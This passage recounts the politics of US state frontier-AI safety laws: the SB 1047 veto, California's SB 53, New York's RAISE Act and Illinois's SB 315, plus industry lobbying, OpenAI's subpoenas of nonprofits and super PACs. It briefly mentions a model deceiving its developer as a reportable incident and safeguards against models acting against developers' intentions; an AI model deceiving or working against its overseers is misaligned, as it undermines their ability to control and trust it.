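By September the coalition looked quite different. On the day of the veto, the sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). It listed several large unions, the National Organization for Women, more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 180 artists. The sponsors said over 4,000 people had called the governor's office that month to ask him to sign. They also offered reporters interviews with Bengio, the Harvard law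 professor Lawrence Lessig, three former OpenAI employees and several actors, including Mark Ruffalo.

Ball's complaint about the actors has some merit, since a union worried about digital copies of its members' voices may support an AI bill without caring much about biological weapons. But legislators rarely ask whether a bill's supporters share the same reasons, and an alliance with unions gave the safety groups influence with Democrats that support from research nonprofits alone could not.

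OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Microsoft took no position. Astral Codex Ten argued that the three companies' opposition disproved the claim that the bill was a plot by large AI companies to keep out competitors. Their opposition is good evidence against a plot, but a rule can still favour large companies that oppose it. The number of trade associations registered as opponents grew from nine in April to 19 in June.

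### Open models and responsibility for copies

Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download and modify them. The Chamber of Commerce warned that the shutdown rule would prevent companies from doing this, since a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The June amendments limited the rule to copies the developer controlled, and Assembly staff told open-source developers they could "rest easy".

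Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source AI community, although by then the bill's text no longer supported that claim.

The bill's opponents had a better argument about responsibility. The bill would have made the original developer guard against harm from modified copies of its model, unless someone else had done enough fine-tuning to take over the responsibility. In the June version, that took 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation used to train the smallest covered model. Assembly staff doubted whether a developer could guarantee the safety of every version below that threshold. They compared OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour could start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens with a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate of GPT-4's training data.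 That estimate was 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards with very little computation and leave its original developer responsible.

The later standard of reasonable care made this less severe, because developers would not have had to prevent every misuse. It still gave companies a reason to be cautious about publishing weights, since they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, warned that the threat of lawsuits would discourage large companies from sharing software with smaller ones. Some large companies probably would have shared less.

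One purpose of the bill was to prevent the free release of models that could, for example, help an amateur spread a deadly virus. But it could also have led developers to withhold harmless models for fear of lawsuits, depriving start-ups and researchers of useful tools. The bill left developers to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones with tests that were still immature in 2024.

Ng also objected that start-ups would have to spend money on lawyers and auditors instead of products. This objection was weaker, because few start-ups could spend $100 million on computing power for a single model. The main risk to start-ups was indirect, in that larger companies might give away fewer models.

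### The polls

Both sides used polls to claim public support. In their veto-day statement, the sponsors said that 77 per cent of California voters backed the bill, but did not include the poll question. Opponents had also released a poll, which caused a minor scandal. Astral Codex Ten parodied its question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would devastate innovation.

People from both sides then agreed on a fairer wording. With that wording, Californians backed the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans.

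The joint poll deserves the most weight because critics of the bill helped write the question. It suggests that the sponsors were right that a majority supported the bill but that their figure of 77 per cent was too high, although differences in timing or sampling could explain some of the gap. Most voters probably knew the bill only from the pollster's description, so a sentence about its costs or benefits could easily change the result. Such support also puts limited pressure on a governor if few people would change their vote over the issue.

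### Dan Hendrycks's company

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Critics argued that SB 1047 would create demand for such services and that Hendrycks, whose organization sponsored the bill, therefore stood to profit from it. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author admires Hendrycks, he responded by giving up about $20 million in AI company shares.

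The critics identified a real conflict of interest. A law requiring companies to test their models could bring customers to a business that sells tests, even if its founder cares only about safety. But the bill's history offers little evidence that Hendrycks designed it for profit. The March text left outside audits largely to the developer's judgement, and the public push to make them compulsory came from the Future of Life Institute and the Assembly committee.

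Giving up the shares removed his direct financial interest, which left him in a better position than Fathom was in later over SB 813.

Opponents also had financial interests. Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned hard against the bill. Neither her Fortune article nor the congressional statements that relied on it mentioned the investment, according to a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Her arguments and Hendrycks's could still be right, but their readers deserved to know who might profit.

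### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly's privacy committee then approved it 8 to 0 and its judiciary committee 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Opposition grew over the summer. Three members of Congress from the San Francisco Bay Area publicly opposed the bill, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

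The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, issued by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the Assembly vote, gives that count as 49 to 15. By either count, the bill had lost support since May and fell short of the 54 Assembly votes needed to override a veto.

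Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 just before the deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors cited the same figure that day to argue that the veto was a setback for the world.

Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models and left smaller, specialised ones unregulated. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

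Astral Codex Ten didn't believe Newsom's first reason and doubted that "a single person in the world" wanted the state to reject the bill because it left out small models. But the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made a similar argument in April, when it wrote that smaller models could be more dangerous than larger ones, although it wasn't asking Wiener to regulate them. Newsom could have addressed this concern by signing the bill and proposing rules for smaller models later, so their omission was a weak reason for having no rules at all.

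The second, more serious reason was much the same as the case Ng had made to KQED, when he accused Wiener of regulating "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". A hospital that uses a chatbot to decide who gets treatment knows far more about the danger than the developer does, so a rule for hospitals makes sense.

Regulating how models are used works less well against deliberate misuse, which was the sponsors' main concern. A terrorist who adapts a published model to design a weapon will not follow rules about how the model may be used. In such a case, a regulator can expect cooperation from the developer but not from anyone further down the chain. The bill also left the state free to regulate hospitals, employers and other users separately.

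Ng's claim that the risks were hypothetical had more support. Wiener himself had told the Senate committee that existing models did not yet have the dangerous abilities the bill described, though he thought tests showed warning signs. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered that people didn't need to believe in a robot uprising to support the bill, because hackers and hostile states could use AI against critical infrastructure. Legislators had to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for better evidence, which might come from a disaster.

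Supporters suspected that politics mattered more than either reason. Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, a technology investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against the bill. This would give Newsom a motive, but the blog offers no evidence that Conway persuaded Newsom. Wiener, whose complaint was easier to substantiate, said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

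In a statement from CalChamber (2024), Jennifer Barrera, the head of the Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom announced the same day that a group of experts, including Li, would help the state develop better safeguards. Wiener promised to work with them.

Ball hoped the safety groups would not respond by joining a broader movement against AI. He suggested that they split SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and thought the two sides could reach a sensible agreement on any one of them. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was much closer to that advice.

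## SB 53 and the later laws in New York and Illinois

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He asked a group of experts to help provide that evidence. Wiener based SB 53, a narrower bill regulating frontier models, on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois then adopted laws with much of the same content.

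### The governor's expert working group

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so critics of that bill could hardly dismiss the group as a front for the bill's sponsors. The group invited comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report in June.

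The report favoured openness about how companies assess risks, an incident reporting system, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It compared AI developers to tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cancer, and to energy companies whose internal studies predicted climate damage. These cases are good evidence that companies sometimes withhold bad news, but they don't show that AI will do comparable harm.

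The group could quote the developers on these risks. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes both statements. A year earlier, Andrew Ng had called such risks hypothetical. The companies' statements made that harder to argue, although they were still predictions.

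Almost everyone in the debate cited the working group. Wiener and the sponsors presented SB 53 as a way to carry out its recommendations. Committee staff quoted it at length in favour of independent audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted its warnings against publishing details of vulnerabilities and against using developers' size to decide which ones to cover.

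In 2024, legislators had to choose between scientists who supported SB 1047 and scientists who opposed it. Both sides accepted the report, so in 2025 legislators could argue about whether a clause matched it. Newsom would also have found it awkward to veto his own experts' recommendations. But the report was broad enough that legislators could choose which parts to follow. The signed law uses a revenue threshold despite the group's doubts about such measures, and it requires no independent audit.

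### New sponsors and familiar people

Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, a new advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. There was still some continuity with the Action Fund, because Nathan Calvin, who had argued for SB 1047 on its behalf, was by then Encode's general counsel. Encode AI (2025) announced the expanded bill in July with statements from Calvin, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, and the computer scientists Hinton and Bengio.

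It is unclear why the Action Fund left. A new sponsor may have suited Wiener, since critics had spent much of 2024 attacking Dan Hendrycks and his company. The Action Fund is also missing from the list of registered supporters in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for the bill's 11 September hearing.

Hendrycks's ideas still reached the committee, whose staff quoted his textbook on the dangers of persuasive AI and his centre's statement on extinction. They also described experiments, including one in which MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The students did not have to make the pathogens, which is harder than identifying them.

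Another example involved a system that neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have covered. In 2022, researchers altered a small, specialised drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. If anything, this supports the objection in Newsom's veto message that small models can be dangerous too.

The list of supporters had 56 entries by September, though three were versions of Encode's name. It included the state's labour federation, the University of California, several parents' groups and one frontier developer, Anthropic. Economic Security California Action again promoted CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, while Woodside's statement dealt only with making companies' safety practices visible. The alliance that had joined these two causes in SB 1047 continued after that bill was vetoed.

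### The July expansion

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none when the bill dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblowers. Wiener added the rules for developers on 8 July, after the bill had moved to the Assembly, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of senators' views on those rules.

The new text applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a safety and security protocol, as under SB 1047. They would also have to publish a report with each new model, along with any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used only inside the company. They would have to report serious incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Unlike SB 1047, the bill set no safety standard for developers to meet.

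At the hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to a further set of amendments that committee staff had outlined. Most made the bill stricter:

- Developers would have to state which dangerous abilities they tested for, what result would count as a warning, and what they would do about it.
- They would have to say whether they could shut down a model, although the bill would not require them to have that ability.
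- They would have to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident put lives in immediate danger.
- From 2030, they would have to hire an independent auditor every year.

The delay until 2030 was a compromise. Commenters on the working group's draft had objected that AI auditing was still immature. Staff agreed but answered that the state could help create a market for auditors by giving companies a reason to hire them.

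One amendment exempted developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Committee staff noted that Anthropic had used this figure in a proposal it published on 7 July, the day before Wiener expanded the bill. This is unusually clear evidence of a company's influence on the text, but the figure stayed in the bill only until September.

### The September cuts

Wiener narrowed the bill on 5 September, six days before its next hearing. He did so to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's September analysis, which doesn't identify who asked for each change. The trade associations' letter in the analysis shows which cuts they welcomed and which they didn't want.

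Wiener dropped the audit requirement and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. The state's Department of Technology would instead make nonbinding annual recommendations to the legislature.

The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies cannot have been behind this change unless their letter was misleading, because they wanted the law to cover risky models whatever the developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built powerful models. Their point was reasonable, and the working group had made it too. It was also convenient for the bill's opponents, since more people would have opposed a law that covered start-ups.

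Contractors lost their whistleblower protection between the July and September texts of SB 53. The July text protected freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk, as well as outside firms that assessed it. The September text protected only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Committee staff pointed out that the bill no longer protected outside testers and auditors, though they may be the people most likely to notice a problem the company has missed. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

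The trade associations had objected to any special whistleblower rules for a single industry. They argued that phrases such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective when researchers often disagreed about risk. But the working group had identified a gap in the general law. A company can ignore its own safety policy and endanger the public without breaking any statute, and an employee who reports this might have no protection. SB 53 closes this gap only for a small group of staff.

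Under the July text, developers would have published their assessments of models in internal use. Large developers now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from the public records law. The trade associations still disliked this, because they considered quarterly reports unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state. Secrecy may encourage companies to be more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a company warned the state about a dangerous model or whether the state responded.

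The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the larger figure had applied only to a company that knowingly put lives at risk more than once. Under the July version, an accidental, harmless violation cost at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it without paying. The September version replaced these tiers with a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and dropped the grace period. In theory, a company could now pay 100 times as much for a late document. The trade associations complained about this and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

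Even so, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it. SB 1047 would have based fines on a model's computing cost, so a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to compute could have led to a $10 million fine.

A less noticed amendment narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. In July, any theft of a frontier model's weights counted, but under the September text a theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 53 therefore would not require a company to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model until someone was hurt as a result. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

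### Turning a company's promises into duties

The signed law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the abilities that would signal catastrophic risk, the safeguards it would use, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. California does not approve the framework. A company could satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it makes little use of them.

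The law has force because it requires developers to follow their own written safety policies. Before 2026, a company that broke its policy risked embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit over misleading claims, but now it can face a civil penalty. A company may rewrite its policy at any time but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

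Anthropic made this argument in its letter of support, telling the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It warned that without a law, companies might have "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A careful developer could then lose business to a careless one, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to want the same rules for everyone.

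Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53, which helped the bill politically by weakening the claim that no serious AI company could accept such a law. But a company's endorsement is poor evidence that a law will change the company's behaviour, especially when the company says it already does most of what the law requires. SB 53 probably does more to stop developers from abandoning existing safeguards than to make them adopt new ones.

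The trade associations thanked Wiener for the amendments but never supported the bill. In September, the committee listed the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opposed unless he made more changes, and Chamber of Progress as opposed outright.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, almost a month before Wiener added comparable duties to SB 53. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill. The two states influenced each other, since the Californian committee used the New York bill to argue for changes to SB 53.

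As passed, the RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation of the safety rules and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it on the model of California's SB 53. The rewritten law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a framework. It no longer prohibits the release of risky models. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline and adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, something SB 53 lacks.

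The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 article on the legal website Mondaq. WXXI News reported in October that developers must register with the state from November 2026.

Encode was also involved in the New York bill. TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that Calvin had worked on it. It is harder to say what any group wrote, because New York, unlike California, does not give outside organisations a formal role as sponsors. The Secure AI Project's role is less clear in New York than in the other two states.

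Accounts conflict on whether New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits. In July 2025, Californian committee staff wrote that it did, and cited this as a reason to add audits to SB 53. Their September comparison of the two bills no longer mentioned the requirement. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. But DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), described Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits, and Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, found no counterpart to the Illinois audit in New York's law. The law firms are probably right, and the other accounts may reflect earlier drafts of the New York bill.

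### Illinois adds annual audits

Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as technical changes to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. In May 2026, a Senate floor amendment replaced its entire text with an AI safety bill. The Senate passed it on 21 May, and the General Assembly completed passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, and the House vote was unanimous. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

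Much of the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* came from California's SB 53. The definition of catastrophic risk and the list of ten subjects that a framework must cover are almost word for word the same. Other Illinois bills borrowed even more openly. *HB4799* (2026) used SB 53's official title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute. Another bill repeated SB 53's legislative findings with little changed except the name of the legislature.

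Illinois seems to have taken its 72-hour deadline and its penalties of $1 million and $3 million from New York. It also requires large developers to file an annual statement identifying their owners and to share the cost of running the scheme.

Copied text is weak evidence of who did the copying, because anyone can download a Californian statute. There is better evidence that the Secure AI Project was involved. Dougherty reported that its policy director, Scott Wisor, was one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. Illinois House Speaker Emanuel Chris Welch instead credits his party's AI working group in *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*. Both accounts can be true, since legislators' working groups usually take advice from advocates.

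The idea of annual audits may have come from Representative Daniel Didech, who carried SB 315 in the House. His earlier proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, included third-party audits and combined rules for frontier developers with rules to protect children from chatbots. But SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 had already included audits, so he could have taken the idea from them.

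From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents but may have to do so on the developer's premises, without taking notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

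TechNet told a Senate committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Wisor had nearly the opposite complaint, that a company can follow a weak framework, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. The auditor checks only whether the company has kept its own promises and met the law's publication rules. Wisor said of such a model that "it's still a risky thing to have out in the world", and he wants outside experts to judge whether a model is ready for release.

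TechNet's objection is weaker than it would have been against SB 1047. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is fairly ordinary audit work, unlike deciding whether it took reasonable care against a catastrophe. But an audit that only checks whether a company kept its own promises is also less useful for safety, as Wisor recognised.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. OpenAI's position had changed considerably since it opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, though the legislation had changed more. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate's AI committee in April that the company still preferred federal rules, but that matching state laws could set "a de facto national direction of travel". A developer that already has to comply with California's law loses little when Illinois adopts similar wording, and it avoids having to follow different rules in each state.

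The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, offered legislators an alternative more generous to the industry. It would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This resembled Dean Ball's trade of oversight for immunity, but required publication instead of certification. SB 315 contains no such protection and preserves any existing rights to sue.

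### What survived from SB 1047

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the three laws. It uses the RAISE Act as amended after Hochul's agreement with the bill's sponsors.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only with revenue above $500 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
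| Safety framework | Required before training; no release if the risk was unreasonable | Must publish and follow its own | Must publish and follow its own | Must publish and follow its own, from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | No annual audit | Every year from 2028 |
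| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could seek damages | No new duty of care; attorney general enforces | No new duty of care; attorney general enforces | No new duty of care; attorney general enforces; existing rights to sue remain |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

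California, New York and Illinois all kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, even though the working group thought computing power worked best as a first filter. All three added a revenue test, which excuses a company with low revenue from the main duties however powerful its model is. They also kept the requirements to write a safety framework and report incidents, and California and Illinois kept protection for whistleblowers.

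The provisions that would have let a state judge a company's decisions mostly disappeared. None of the three laws prohibits releasing a model because it is too dangerous, or requires a developer to be able to shut one down. In July 2025, California's legislators reduced the shutdown rule to a disclosure, and the final list of subjects for a framework omits the disclosure too. SB 1047's requirement that data centres check on customers who might be training a large model is also gone.

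California removed the audit requirement from SB 53, and Illinois brought it back. An Illinois audit will be useful in other states too, because a developer normally has one safety framework for the whole country and must publish a redacted version of the audit report.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, twice their share of the population. Frontier developers are unlikely to give up that market to avoid publishing a safety framework. The description fits the shared rules on disclosure better than the rules that differ. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to tell California but three days to tell Illinois, so developers will probably follow the shorter deadline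 for both.

### The first months of compliance

Of the three laws, only SB 53 has been in force long enough for anyone to have experience with it. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

The first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. In February, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording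 was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. This is a weakness of making companies follow their own frameworks, because vague promises are harder to enforce than precise ones. The July version of SB 53 would have addressed this by requiring auditors to report any part of a protocol that was too unclear for them to tell whether the company had followed it. That requirement was dropped with the rest of the audit clause. Illinois did not copy it, although auditors there must describe any material departures from the law's requirements.

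As of early October 2026, California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53. Companies may be complying, the state may still be investigating, or nobody may be looking closely for violations. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first summary of incident reports by 1 January 2027, without naming the companies involved. Illinois's first summary is due two years later.

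## How AI companies opposed the bills and the groups behind them

While Scott Wiener was taking SB 1047 through the California legislature in 2024, AI companies were campaigning in Washington against strict federal rules. Politico reported that a loose alliance led by IBM and Meta, which included the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, presented AI more as a business opportunity than as a threat to humanity. Its members argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake the United States in AI.

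Some members of Congress became more cautious about regulating AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI left him "freaked out", and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House AI task force and wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, spent months talking with IBM and its allies, and called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". Lobbying may not be the main reason for the change. Lieu's question was one any legislator should ask, and in 2024 the safety groups had little hard evidence with which to answer it.

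### What each side spent on lobbying

Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and OpenAI spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to the watchdog Issue One, which reviewed federal reports for Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Meta accounted for about half of that, by Transformer's count.

At the rate they were spending in late 2023, two safety groups, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, would together have spent about $800,000 a year on lobbying, roughly a sixtieth of what the four companies spent in 2025. The gap in lobbying on AI safety is probably smaller, because the companies also lobby on taxes, privacy, competition and chip exports, and more safety groups have started lobbying since 2023.

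Anthropic supports some of the same rules as the safety groups, so its lobbying can't all be counted as opposition to them. It spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, to $1.02 million.

### Trips for congressional aides

Technology companies also reach congressional staff through sponsored travel. In May 2026, the ITI Institute, an affiliate of a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of Lieu and Valerie Foushee,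 two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

Four days after the aides returned from their three days in Austin, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft federal AI bill, which would have stopped states from passing new AI rules for three years. The trade association praised it. Aides must have spent months writing the 269-page draft, so the trip can't have shaped much of it, though the timing looks bad. The companies had more to gain from meeting the people who would later revise the text.

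The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that a political fundraising firm set up in December 2024, has paid for House and Senate aides to visit AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. David Moore (2026) found in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that 12 of the group's 15 advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six have lobbied for AI companies such as OpenAI.

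A company gets much less access from a trip than a fellow gets from working in one office for a year. But a trip reaches a dozen offices at once, and companies don't have to help pay anyone's salary. Several did so for the AAAS fellows in 2023.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California Assembly, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that was one of the bill's sponsors. He withheld the details until Newsom had signed the bill, then accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

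The subpoena came from a lawsuit unrelated to the bill, in which Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. Most concern Musk, Meta or OpenAI's corporate structure. One is for the name of every Encode funder, and another is for all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin said the last request would have covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

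Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to join the litigation without fully disclosing its funding, and that subpoenas were a routine way to find out more. He said lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that the law firm's process server had phoned Calvin beforehand. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on "harmonization with other standards".

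That last claim is generous to OpenAI. The company had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. According to Kwon, OpenAI had signed the European code. It would still have had safety duties under that code, so it was not simply trying to escape regulation, but California could not have enforced those duties.

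OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that the group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. Kwon pointed out that Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53. But the subpoena to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly sought everything about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year earlier.

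OpenAI had good reason to ask Encode whether Musk was paying it, and could also have asked whether he had worked with the group on SB 1047, which he publicly supported. OpenAI didn't need every message about a bill that would regulate it to get those answers. A judge in the case said that, after seeing how much OpenAI was requesting, the court was reconsidering its decision to allow part of the inquiry. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

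Encode refused to hand over the documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never responded. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars or more. The subpoenas also affected Johnston's group, which could not find an insurer, and at least one insurer cited the dispute. Nobody has shown that the subpoenas changed the text of SB 53, or proved that OpenAI meant to frighten the bill's supporters.

### Two networks of super PACs

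The companies' investors and executives then turned to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, gets most of its money from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. As a super PAC, it can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It supports candidates of both parties who favour a single national approach to AI.

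Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, including $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Leading the Future also copied Fairshake's practice of running advertisements on whatever issues voters care about, even if the advertisements never mention the industry. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, said members of both parties were scared of facing the same treatment. If he is right, a super PAC can discourage a legislator from sponsoring a bill without spending anything in that legislator's district.

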